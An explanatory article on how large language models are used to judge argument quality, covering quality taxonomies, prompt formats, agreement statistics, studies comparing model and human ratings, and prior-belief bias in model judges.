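# Large language models as judges of argument quality: bias, bias amplification and self-consistency

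## What argument quality is and how a language model is made to judge it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM judge is an LLM used to evaluate writing against a criterion, either by scoring one piece or by choosing between two. People use LLM judges to assess argument quality, among other things. Argument quality is how good an argument is, which is different from whether its conclusion is true. For example, a careful argument can reach a false conclusion.

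Automated scoring of arguments is older than LLMs. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveyed programs that graded the evidence, organisation or argument strength of student essays, and one that dealt with the winning side in Oxford-style debates. Researchers had to build each program for a single task. With an LLM, a written instruction replaces most of that building, so researchers can use the same model to grade essays, judge debates or rank forum posts by changing the instruction.

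Developers also use the verdicts to build other models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists model improvement and the production of labelled data among the main uses of LLM judges, alongside evaluation. A developer can have a judge compare two outputs and then train a model towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes several such systems, including some in which a model learns from verdicts on its own output.

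Using LLMs in courts and tribunals is a more recent prospect. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, note proposals to use them as legal decision assistants and even as first-instance decision-makers. They also point out that a debate judge decides who argued better, whereas a legal judge uses the arguments to help decide the case.

### Three dimensions of quality

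The most widely used taxonomy of argument quality in this field comes from Wachsmuth and colleagues, who drew it from argumentation theory and rhetoric from Aristotle onwards. It has 15 dimensions: three main ones, their eleven subdimensions, and an overall score.

The logical dimension is cogency. An argument is cogent if its premises (the reasons it offers) are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. The rhetorical dimension is effectiveness, or how well the argument persuades a target audience of the author's position. The dialectical dimension is reasonableness, or whether the argument helps to settle the issue under discussion in a way the audience can accept. Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency each have a "local" version, which concerns the premises and conclusion of a single argument, and a "global" version, which concerns the argument's place in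 the wider debate.

An invented example shows how far the dimensions can come apart:

> Two weeks after the council switched off the speed camera on Elm Street, a car hit my neighbour's daughter outside the school. She is nine, and she will walk with a stick for the rest of her life. No parent should ever get that phone call. We need a camera on every street in this town.

| Dimension | Part | Condition | The camera argument |
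|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | The premises are worth believing | Met; nothing in the story is implausible |
| | Local relevance | The premises bear on the conclusion | Partly met; the crash happened where a camera had gone |
| | Local sufficiency | Together, the premises justify the conclusion | Not met; one crash on one street |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | The author comes across as worth believing | Met; the author knows the family |
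| | Emotional appeal | Feeling makes the audience more open | Strongly met |
| | Clarity | The language is plain and stays on the issue | Met |
| | Appropriateness | The style suits the issue | Mostly met |
| | Arrangement | The material comes in the right order | Met; the story leads up to the demand |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | The audience accepts the argument and its manner | Mixed; some will object to the use of a child's injury |
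| | Global relevance | The argument helps to resolve the issue | Slightly met |
| | Global sufficiency | The author answers foreseeable objections | Not met; no word on cost, privacy or speed bumps |

The argument's logical weakness is almost entirely in local sufficiency. The crash came after the switch-off, but this does not show that the switch-off caused it, and Elm Street, which has a school, is weak evidence about every other street. The argument would still persuade many readers to sign the petition.

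*Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, a 2020 study that used the same dimensions, treats an argument's overall quality as a subjective weighting of the other 14. Two readers could therefore agree on every row of the table and still rate the argument differently overall, because one wants a good petition and the other wants a good policy paper. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) adds another dimension from research on public deliberation, which covers inclusiveness and accessibility.

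In real data, scores on the main dimensions tend to rise and fall together. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 320 short texts from online debate portals from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each dimension. In the 304 texts that all three considered arguments, cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. This may be because logical arguments persuade, or because raters who find a text persuasive judge its logic more kindly. The correlation fits both explanations, and human raters agree only moderately on many of these scores. An argument like the one about the camera is therefore useful, because a judge that scores it high on cogency has probably assessed its persuasiveness instead of its logic.

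### From a prompt to a verdict

According to Chehbouni and colleagues, an LLM judge takes as input the item to judge, the criteria, the form of judgement (one item alone, a pair or a longer list) and, optionally, a reference such as a model answer. It outputs a score, label or ranking, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. Arguments seldom have a model answer, so the judgement depends mostly on the criteria.

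In pointwise judging the model scores one text alone. A prompt for the camera argument could read:

> Issue: Should the town put a speed camera on every street?
> Argument: (the text above)
> Criterion: local sufficiency. The reasons, taken together, are enough to justify the conclusion.
> Rate the argument on this criterion: 3 (high), 2 (medium), 1 (low) or ? (cannot judge). Give only the rating.

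*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, with prompts of roughly this shape on the texts that Wachsmuth's experts had scored. One version of the prompt used the experts' definitions, and another used simplified definitions made for students. GPT-3.5 gave mostly medium ratings with the expert definitions, but it rated the same arguments high more often with the student definitions. The meaning of a "2" from a pointwise judge therefore depends on the prompt. PaLM 2 returned no rating in 4,972 cases, about 23%, mostly because its content policies blocked arguments on graphic topics or with offensive wording. These gaps are not random, so the remaining scores cover a less graphic and less offensive set of arguments than the original one.

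In pairwise judging, the model is given two texts and picks the better one. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, gave 12 openly available models two arguments on the same topic, labelled A and B, and told them to decide which was logically (or rhetorically, or dialectically) stronger and to reply only "A", "B" or "Tie". The zero-shot prompt contained only the arguments and this instruction. The few-shot prompt added three solved examples from the same topic. The chain-of-thought prompt added guiding questions based on the parts of the dimension being judged, such as which argument better anticipates objections, but the model still returned only the label.

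"Stronger" is ambiguous here. Wachsmuth and colleagues left "strength" out of their taxonomy because writers on argument use it both for arguments that persuade an audience and for arguments that should. Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own set-up. They did not instruct the models in the prompt to disregard the other dimensions, so a model might count confident phrasing as good logic.

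An LLM's output also depends on chance, because the model draws each next piece of text from a set of probabilities. The same prompt can yield different verdicts on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and ran every prompt at least three times. Ocampo and colleagues set it to 1, ran every comparison three times and took the majority answer.

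In pairwise judging, the judge doesn't have to decide what counts as a "2", and people find it easier too. But it requires many comparisons. The collection that Ocampo and colleagues used holds 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, or about 64 per topic. A topic with 64 arguments has 2,016 possible pairs, so the 20 topics have about 40,000 in total. The collection contains human choices for 13,952 of these pairs, and a statistical model must estimate the full ranking from that sample.

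The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each argument *i* a positive strength *g*<sub>i</sub> and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *g*<sub>i</sub> / (*g*<sub>i</sub> + *g*<sub>j</sub>)

Suppose the camera argument has strength 2, a rival argument with crash figures from twelve streets has strength 6, and a bare slogan has strength 1. The argument with the figures then beats the camera argument with probability 6/8, or 75%, and beats the slogan with probability 6/7, about 86%. The camera argument beats the slogan with probability 2/3. These probabilities depend only on the ratios between strengths, so doubling all three strengths would not change them. In practice, the analyst starts from the observed choices and estimates the strengths that make those choices most probable. If one argument wins 15 of 20 comparisons with another, and there are no other data, the estimated ratio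 of their strengths is 3 to 1. Ocampo and colleagues counted each tie as a win for both arguments.

The formula assumes that a single scale can account for the judge's choices. In the example, odds of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1 imply odds of 6 to 1 between the figures and the slogan. If the judge split evenly on that pair, the fitted strengths would be a compromise between the conflicting results. The formula also assumes that the choices reflect the quality in question. If a judge picked the camera argument for its pathos when the prompt concerned logic, the formula would still give that argument a high "logical" strength.

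### Agreement beyond chance

To find out how good a judge is, researchers usually compare its verdicts with human ones. This is meta-evaluation, the evaluation of the evaluator. For rankings they use correlations. For individual verdicts they can count how often judge and human agree, but some agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa takes that share out:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

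Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose a judge and a human each choose A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, and they agree on 85% of the pairs. By chance, both would choose A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both would choose B in another 25%, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

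The same 85% agreement can give a much lower kappa when both raters use one label far more often than the other. If both label 90% of arguments "acceptable" and 10% "unacceptable", chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, about 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, makes a similar correction and also works for more than two raters and for ordered scales such as 1 to 3.

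Under the standard formula, a judge that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0, because it agrees with the human exactly as often as chance predicts. Random guessing also gives a kappa close to 0. Ocampo and colleagues report kappas of 0.41 to 0.44 for a baseline that always answers "A" and about 0.29 for random guesses, which the standard formula cannot produce. The kappas in that study are therefore best compared with its own baselines, not with kappas from other studies.

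### Bias, noise and the two ways to fail

A judge's errors can be systematic or random. Suppose a judge compares the camera argument with the crash figures ten times, on logic alone. If it picks the camera argument four times, and its errors on other pairs show no pattern either, the errors are noise. If it picks the camera argument all ten times, and also picks the more emotional text in other pairs, the judge is biased. Bias is a systematic lean caused by something other than the quality being judged. Repeating the same comparison will reveal the noise but not the bias, because the biased judge's answers will look consistent.

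Random error and bias also need different remedies. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent across runs, the majority verdict of three runs is right about 78% of the time. But if bias has lowered its accuracy to 30% on some class of arguments, the same vote lowers it further, to about 22%.

Measurement theory, which social scientists use to turn abstract concepts into scores, makes a parallel distinction between reliability and validity. A procedure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if its scores reflect the concept they are meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. They also describe the steps at which validity can be lost, from a broad concept to a precise definition, then to a scoring procedure and finally to the scores. For an LLM judge, the concept might be "a good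 argument", the definition cogency, the procedure a prompt, and the scores numbers from 1 to 3.

Whether scores are valid depends on what they are taken to mean. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for users of LLM judges, ties validity to whether the scores can be interpreted in terms of the defined concept. A judge that rewards pathos might give valid scores for effectiveness but not for cogency. Terminology varies across the field, however, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses "reliability" as an umbrella term that includes both validity and resistance to bias.

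Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly stable but useless. They tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, which is close to local sufficiency, though not the same as argument quality. Some of their edits changed only the wording. Others made the claim overreach, for instance by widening "in this basin" to "in all basins" or by deleting a hedge, and human annotators confirmed that these edits changed the correct verdict. With the judges set to comparable levels of stability, their verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, a failure that a test of stability alone would have missed.

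Better models do not necessarily fix a validity problem. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, a 2026 study of AI agents working in teams, describes a judge that was meant to count falsehoods that agents asserted. It flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including statements in which one agent reported another's mistake. The same error appeared in the labels of three capable judges under the original scoring rule. Because the miscounted statements were more common on one side of the experiment, they biased the comparison rather than just adding noise.

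### When no verdict is correct

All this is harder to test because arguments don't come with a true score. A researcher can check a sum or a date against the right answer, but can only compare a rating of the camera argument with what people think of it. Researchers usually collect several human ratings, merge them into one "gold label" and count any departure from it as an error. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that no such label exists for many items, because the criterion is ambiguous or the raters disagree for good reasons. If three raters out of five find the camera argument acceptable, the gold label is "acceptable", and a judge that agrees with the other two is marked wrong, just as it would be if all five had found the argument acceptable.

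Some disagreement between raters is error, as when someone misreads the text or clicks the wrong box. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) starts from the problem that variation between raters may be either meaningful or error. With arguments, this problem comes partly from the definitions themselves. Effectiveness means success with a target audience, so parents and the council's accountants could give the camera argument different scores and both be right.

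Human raters and LLM judges can be given different instructions for the same criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues found this in studies that used SummEval, a well-known set of human ratings of news summaries. The human raters had received a definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies that tested LLM judges on the same data changed the definition, left it out, or used scales from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100. Agreement with the human scores is then weak evidence that the judge applied the same criterion as the human raters.

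Without a known correct answer, researchers can still test an LLM judge by repeating a question, rewording it or swapping the order of two arguments, and checking whether the verdict changes. None of these should affect it. Suttle and Lillis did something similar for law. They took 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had split, which is evidence that competent experts disagree. They kept the facts fixed and varied which LLM argued for each side before an LLM judge. According to a June 2026 report in Scottish Legal News, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average across 20 model configurations, and more than 90% in some match-ups.

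A rate of 50% would mean that the quality of advocacy made no difference, which would be a fault in a judge whose job includes listening to the parties. A rate near 100% would mean that the better advocate wins whatever the merits. Suttle and Lillis want a judge between the two, open to persuasion but not unduly so. There is no agreed rate for hard cases.

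## How closely model verdicts match human judgements of arguments

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 is now mainly of historical interest, because both models are long out of date and had clear defects as judges. GPT-3.5 tended to give medium ratings under the experts' definitions, although the human raters had used all three levels about equally, and PaLM 2 left many cases unrated. The study's evidence on the human raters remains more useful than its results for the models.

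The three experts reached an overall Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On local sufficiency, it was only 0.27. Mirzakhmedova's team also had students rate the arguments using simpler definitions. The students reached 0.37, but this overstates their agreement because when an argument had more than three student ratings, the team kept the three that agreed most. Agreement between students and experts was 0.25.

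Because people's scores differed so much, the team compared models with humans only on arguments that all three experts, or all three students, had scored identically. For the experts' cogency scores, this left 122 of 304 arguments. PaLM 2's best results, an alpha of 0.71 on appropriateness and on global relevance, come from subsets of about 100 arguments or fewer. GPT-3.5 did worse, and on both kinds of sufficiency it disagreed with the experts more than expected by chance. A model that does well on arguments with unanimous scores may still do badly on the rest, and the experts' scores differed on more than half of the arguments for every dimension.

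The team also recommended LLMs as extra raters, because adding five runs of PaLM 2 to the expert panel raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. But adding only the first run lowered it to 0.37. Much of the rise reflects agreement between PaLM 2's own runs, which were almost identical. In a panel of three experts and five runs, 10 of the 28 pairs of raters are two PaLM 2 runs.

### Twelve open models on 13,952 pairs

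In May 2026, Ocampo and colleagues published a much larger test on short arguments from online debate portals. They used 12 models from five families, with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran each model with three prompts, and each of the 36 resulting set-ups judged all 13,952 pairs of arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The team then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts and compared the resulting ranking of the 1,271 arguments with the ranking from human choices.

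Llama-70B with three solved examples did best, with a rank correlation of 0.477, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Qwen2.5-72B without examples reached 0.466, but the difference was not statistically significant. Llama-70B's Kendall's tau, a second rank measure, was 0.327, which means that the model and human rankings put two randomly drawn arguments in the same order about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

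No prompt helped every model. The solved examples improved Llama-70B slightly but made most of the small and medium-sized models worse. Llama-70B did about equally well on logic (0.479), rhetoric (0.488) and dialectic (0.464), which Ocampo's team takes as a sign that the three are equally hard to judge. But a model that gave each argument one overall score and repeated it for all three dimensions would produce much the same result, because the human scores on those dimensions are correlated.

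The figures below are averages over the three dimensions. The last column is Cohen's kappa, estimated with the standard formula from the published agreement rates and label shares.

| Judge | Rank correlation with humans | Agreement on pairs | Published kappa | Standard kappa (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, few-shot | 0.477 | 52.9% | 0.493 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, zero-shot | 0.466 | 50.8% | 0.467 | 0.18 |
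| Mistral-7B, zero-shot | 0.232 | 26.9% | 0.162 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-22B, zero-shot | −0.094 | 42.9% | 0.381 | 0.06 |
| Always "A" | 0.121 | 46.9% | 0.427 | 0.07 |
| Random labels | −0.014 | 35.8% | 0.286 | 0.04 |

Agreement on pairs is a poor guide by itself to how well a model's ranking matches the human one, as the two Mistral models show. Mistral-22B answered "B" about 90% of the time, so it usually agreed with the human when the human chose B, which was in about 41% of pairs, but its ranking had no useful relation to the human one. Mistral-7B answered "Tie" in most pairs and so agreed with people much less often. Its other verdicts were still informative enough to produce a weak but real correlation with the human ranking.

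### What the kappa of 0.493 is worth

Ocampo and colleagues describe Llama-70B's kappa of 0.493 as moderate agreement, but, as the scores of the two baselines show, the figure does not follow the standard formula. The label shares in the paper's appendix allow an estimate of the standard kappa. On logic, the human raters chose A in 44.6% of pairs, B in 41.0% and Tie in 14.4%. Llama-70B chose A in 64.7%, B in 31.4% and Tie in 3.8%. Chance agreement is then

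*p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.446 × 0.647 + 0.410 × 0.314 + 0.144 × 0.038 ≈ 0.423

and with the published agreement of 53.0%

κ = (0.530 − 0.423) / (1 − 0.423) ≈ 0.19

The same calculation gives 0.20 for rhetoric and 0.19 for dialectic. On the customary scale, values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement.

Even 0.19 is probably too high. On logic, the human chose A 44.6% of the time, so a judge that always answers "A" must agree with the human 44.6% of the time, but the published agreement rate is 48.3%. The published rates for the other two dimensions are also about 3.7 percentage points too high. The published kappas are odd too, because they fit the published agreement rates only if chance agreement was between about 7% and 14%, depending on the set-up, whereas random guessing among three labels would agree with anyone a third of the time.

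Ocampo's team names Cohen's kappa without giving a formula, but one error in the analysis would explain both oddities. According to documentation from Webis (2020), the research group that publishes the data, each argument's number is unique only within its discussion, so arguments from different discussions can share a number. If the analysis recorded each verdict as the winning argument's number instead of as "A" or "B", there would be many labels instead of three, which would lower chance agreement. Opposite verdicts would also count as agreement whenever the two arguments shared a number. If about 9% of pairs did, this error would reproduce the kappas of both baselines on all three dimensions to within 0.01. It would also put Llama-70B's true agreement near 50% and its standard kappa near 0.14. This is an inference from the totals, and only the analysis code could confirm it. The rank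 correlations show no similar problem, since random labels score close to 0 on them.

### One vote per pair

Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) collected the human choices for *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*. They paid online crowd workers eight cents for every five comparisons. Only one worker judged each pair on each dimension. Without knowing how often a second worker would have agreed, we can't tell what agreement rate a perfect judge could reach on these pairs.

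Gienapp's team deliberately collected only one vote per pair. On an earlier collection with five votes for every pair, they had tested how small a sample could recover the full ranking. One vote on 176 of the 496 possible pairs per topic gave scores that correlated at 0.82 with those from all the votes, and one vote on 368 pairs gave 0.92. For a fixed budget, votes on new pairs generally improved the ranking more than repeat votes on old ones. In the collection that Ocampo's team used, each argument appears in about 22 comparisons, close to the number per argument in the larger sample. The errors of individual workers therefore largely cancel in the ranking, though they remain in the pairwise labels. These errors can explain much of the low agreement on pairs, but probably only a small part of the gap between 0.477 and 1.

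Some of that distance may come from how the questions were worded. Workers answered "Which text has the better logical structure?", while the models had to choose the logically stronger argument. An argument can be neatly structured and still have insufficient premises, like the one for speed cameras. For rhetoric, the workers compared "style of speech", and for dialectic, they chose the text that would be more useful in a debate.

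The workers also tended to prefer longer arguments. Word count correlates with the human scores at 0.63 to 0.65, so ranking the arguments by length would match those scores better than any of the 12 models did. The best model, Llama-70B, reached about 0.47. Gienapp and colleagues argue that much of this preference for length is legitimate, since a solid argument needs some length and many of the very short texts deserved their low scores. Among texts of more than 100 words, the correlation between length and human scores falls to between 0.28 and 0.37. Even so, a model could match the human scores more closely by favouring longer texts, without judging arguments any better.

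Ties also lower the agreement rate, because workers declared a tie in 14% to 18% of pairs and Llama-70B did so in fewer than 4%. Based on the published figures, the model agreed with workers in roughly 60% of the pairs in which the worker named a winner.

The models agreed with each other far more than with people. The rankings from Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B correlate at 0.82 with each other, but both correlate below 0.48 with the human ranking. Both models may detect a quality that hurried workers missed, or models with similar training may share preferences that people don't have. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases, supports the second explanation for its own data. Its three model judges ranked the tested settings consistently, but in a shared pattern that differed from the human scores. Ocampo's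 data don't settle which explanation applies, and agreement between the models is not evidence that either model's ranking is correct.

All 12 models are openly available, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. The correlations may well be higher for newer judges, but the problems with single votes, wording and length would remain because they are in the human data.

### Long speeches and harsher scores

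Debate speeches provide a better human benchmark. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches averaging about 600 words, each rated by 15 experienced annotators. Expert human debaters delivered 152 of them, and the rest came from older automatic systems, including GPT-2 (2019) and Project Debater, which IBM built to debate people. Annotators rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the text was a good opening speech for its side. The 23 model judges received nearly the same instructions, which removes the mismatch in wording.

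The team took pairs of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one of the two with a model and recalculated the pair's agreement (kappa). Several models agreed with the remaining annotator about as well as the person they replaced, and Qwen-72B agreed better. The team also compared each model's ranking of all the speeches with the average of the 15 human scores. Larger models generally did better on this measure, although o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, lagged behind some less advanced ones.

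The two measures can favour different judges. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B, but its ranking was further from the human one, probably because the smaller model used the five points of the scale in proportions closer to those people used. Developers could therefore reasonably choose different judges depending on whether they need a ranking or scores on a human scale.

The stronger judges generally scored speeches lower than people did, especially machine-generated ones. Qwen-72B and the annotators both gave human speeches about 4 on average, but Qwen-72B gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than the annotators did. With a pass mark of 3, the average GPT-2 speech would pass with the annotators and fail with Qwen-72B, even though both scored it below the human speeches.

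Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong model judges may exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches, and that averaging the ratings of 15 people smooths out extreme opinions. Averaging can explain why human scores cluster more closely, but not a two-point difference between group averages, because combining individual ratings leaves their overall mean unchanged. That difference has to come from how people and models score.

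The team then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and five of the best model judges all rated these above the human experts' speeches. The result held for judges from other developers, so self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own or related writing, cannot be the whole explanation. But no human rated the new speeches, so the experiment does not show whether a human audience would also prefer them. The judges had shown that they could rank human speeches against the output of much older systems, but they may not be able to rank them against fluent modern text. The formats also differed, as the human speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary.

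### How often people agree with each other

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) developed a method for steering how a model composes an argument and used LLM judges to rate the results. To measure directly how well one of those judges, GPT-5-mini, agreed with people about persuasiveness, they recruited 288 people online. Each person saw 10 pairs of machine-written arguments for banning single-use plastics and had to choose one from each pair. The pairs came from a pool of 50, so each pair received nearly 60 votes on average.

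Two people who judged the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from random choices, and alpha was 0.118. GPT-5-mini matched the majority choice on 36 of the 50 pairs (72.0%). With so few pairs, the plausible range for that rate is about 58% to 83%.

It is tempting to conclude that the model beats people by 72 to 56, but the two numbers measure different things. The 56% compares one person with another, and the 72% compares the model with a majority. Suppose that in every pair a share *q* of people prefer the more popular argument. Two random people then agree with probability

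*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

which equals 0.56 when *q* is about 0.67. A typical person would thus match the majority about 67% of the time, or somewhat less if some pairs are more contested than others. The model's 72% is slightly above that. Under the same assumption, the model would agree with a randomly chosen person about 58% of the time (0.72 × 0.67 + 0.28 × 0.33), almost the same as two people agree with each other.

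A predictor that always matched the majority would agree with individual people only about 67% of the time on these pairs. With a single vote per pair, as in the data that Ocampo's team used, it would appear to be wrong on about a third of them.

Bamberger and colleagues made a fairer comparison by leaving out one person at a time and checking whether GPT-5-mini's judgements or that person's were closer to everyone else's. The model's were at least as close 84.1% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-5-mini could stand in for one participant on this topic, but the study didn't test any other topic or judge.

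Legal training does not seem to remove the disagreement. Suttle and Lillis gave two law graduates 180 pairs of model-written legal arguments, each pair arguing the same side of the same case, and asked them which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%. Both still gave their highest overall rating to GPT-5.1, which the LLM judges also found the most persuasive. Totals can show which advocate is best even when individual verdicts are close to random, because inconsistent errors average out over many pairs.

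Human raters agree more closely on some other tasks. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested LLM judges on general responses instead of arguments, and its nine annotators had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. When people agree that closely, an LLM judge that disagrees with them is probably wrong. People agree less about arguments, so some of the disagreement between LLM judges and humans reflects disagreement among the humans.

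The size of that part depends on the arguments as well as the raters, so a ceiling measured on one collection does not carry over to another. The plastics arguments all came from one model and one method, so many pairs were probably close in quality. Debate portals contain both careful reasoning and near-nonsense, and people should find it easier to agree on pairs that differ that much.

### Whether the majority is the right yardstick

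The argument for majority voting is that it removes careless errors, provided they are independent. If most raters favour longer texts, or conclusions they already agree with, voting preserves the error and makes the label look more certain than it is.

Whether the majority's judgement should carry any weight also depends on which quality is being judged. Effectiveness is an argument's effect on an audience, so the audience's reactions are the relevant evidence. But a majority label doesn't show how divided the audience was, so the share of people who prefer each argument would be a better target for effectiveness.

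For cogency, by contrast, trained raters who can give reasons seem a better standard than a popular vote. One crash on Elm Street does not justify cameras on every street, even if many readers find the story convincing. But the experts' agreement on local sufficiency was low (an alpha of 0.27), so training alone does not produce a dependable standard, and a majority of three experts is weak evidence that a model is wrong.

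Replacing one human rater with a model and checking whether agreement falls is a way to test the model without needing a correct answer. The test suits practical decisions, such as whether a model can take over some of the rating work, but it is easy to pass when people agree only 56% of the time. Passing it also does not justify replacing every rater with the same model, because the different prejudices of 288 people partly cancel out, whereas a single model applies the same prejudices to every argument.

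Reasonableness and effectiveness both depend on whom the argument addresses, and the majority label depends on who rated it. If parents prefer the camera argument and the council's accountants don't, the majority label will depend on how many of each the researcher recruited. Reporting a model's agreement with each group separately would show whose standards its verdicts reflect. This comparison requires several raters from each group on every pair, the opposite of the design that Gienapp's team found most economical for ranking arguments.

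## When the judge's own beliefs change its rating of an argument

An LLM judge has a prior-belief bias if it rates an argument higher because it agrees with the conclusion. For example, a judge that has learned from its training data that speed cameras save lives might, because of that belief, give an argument for installing them a high score for logic.

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested for this bias with 1,263 claims, of which 473 were subjective, 442 were misinformation and 348 were harmful, such as stereotypes about social groups. Their dataset, ConvinceQA, contains 27,756 arguments for and against these claims, about 22 per claim, ranging from bare one-sentence assertions to well-developed cases. Fifteen models rated the arguments' persuasiveness from 1 to 7 under four prompts, one of which told them to judge the rhetoric whether or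 not they agreed.

The model gave the sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1. It gave the same sentence with "cannot" instead of "can" a 6, with praise for its "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although the sentence contains neither. Human raters gave both versions a 1. In the most extreme cases, models gave bare assertions that agreed with their training a 6 or 7 and well-made arguments for the opposite view a 1 or 2, even when they were prompted to rate only the rhetoric.

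The average gaps are smaller. In the 12 models with published figures, the bare denial of a harmful claim outscored the bare claim by an average of between 0.78 points (Qwen3-4B) and 2.56 points (Aya-Expanse-8B). The largest average gap in any category was 3.4 points, out of a possible 6. DeepSeek v3.2, by far the largest of the openly available models, had a gap of 2.51, so size alone doesn't remove the bias. None of the 12 is among the strongest models of late 2026.

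No prompt removed the gap on harmful claims or misinformation, and telling the models to set agreement aside widened it in 35% to 43% of conditions. Zahraei and colleagues also read eight models' explanations for scoring bare assertions at 5 or more. Of these explanations, 1% cited specific studies that the text never mentioned, and 11% appealed to an unnamed scientific consensus. The other 88% noted that the text had no evidence, but the models gave it a high score anyway. One explanation for a score of 6 called the claim a "generally accepted truth" that "lacks supporting evidence". These explanations show that the models could detect the missing evidence, although a model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached a score.

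### When a judge may use what it knows

A judge that uses its own knowledge is not always biased. A cogent argument needs acceptable premises, and a judge must know something about the subject to tell whether they are worth believing. The rival camera argument should lose marks for logic if it cites crash figures that the judge knows to be invented. Du, Kümpel and colleagues similarly argue in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* that a model should sometimes accept the beliefs users express and sometimes set them aside in favour of what it already knows.

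It is harder to say whether knowledge of the conclusion should count. In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion must be true if all the premises are, so

P(all premises true) ≤ P(conclusion true)

If a judge gives the bleach cure a probability of 0.1%, it cannot consistently give the premises of a valid argument for the cure a joint probability above 0.1%. It is therefore justified in lowering the argument's cogency score even if it can't tell which premise is false. But knowing that a conclusion is true can't justify a higher score, because a true conclusion can follow from absurd premises or come with no premises at all. *BiasScope* (2026), which deals with LLM judges in general, lists this mistake as "fallacy-oversight bias", in which the judge considers only whether the conclusion is correct and misses faults such as circular reasoning.

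Because of this asymmetry, the low scores for well-made arguments in favour of false claims are the weaker evidence of bias. Many of them would be correct as scores for logic and are errors only because the models had to rate persuasiveness. A model may also avoid giving high marks to dangerous text, even if it judges the rhetoric to be effective. The explanation for the bleach score mentions both the danger and the lack of scientific support.

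The high scores for bare assertions are much harder to defend, because these texts have no premises for the judge to find acceptable. A surprising claim does need more support than a familiar one, which might justify scores of 1 and 2 for the two bleach sentences, but not 1 and 6. A model might also take "persuasive" to mean "likely to be accepted", since most readers do accept that bleach is no cure. But those readers already believed it, so the sentence did not persuade them, and the human scores of 1 suggest that people rated whether the sentence itself would change a reader's mind.

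RevealQA, a second dataset from the same team, leaves less room for knowledge to explain a difference in ratings. Its 2,947 pairs of statements cover 81 social groups, and the statements in each pair differ only in the group they name. Gemma-2-9b gave a 7 to a statement that Black people should be allowed to own property and a 1 to the same statement about White people, writing that the second statement "perpetuates racism". GPT-4o-mini refused to answer whether atheists or Jews were more moral, but it rated the persuasiveness of "Atheists are moral" at 5 and "Jews are moral" at 2.

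No fact about property rights could justify Gemma's two scores, but they probably don't express a belief that White people should not own property. The model may instead have reacted to the sentence's resemblance to white-supremacist text. Zahraei and colleagues found that WildJailbreak, a safety-training dataset, contained 42 claims of White superiority for a model to refuse and none of Black superiority, which fits this explanation. Retraining a model on balanced data would test the link. Either way, the example shows a bias caused by content, though "prior belief" may be the wrong name for it.

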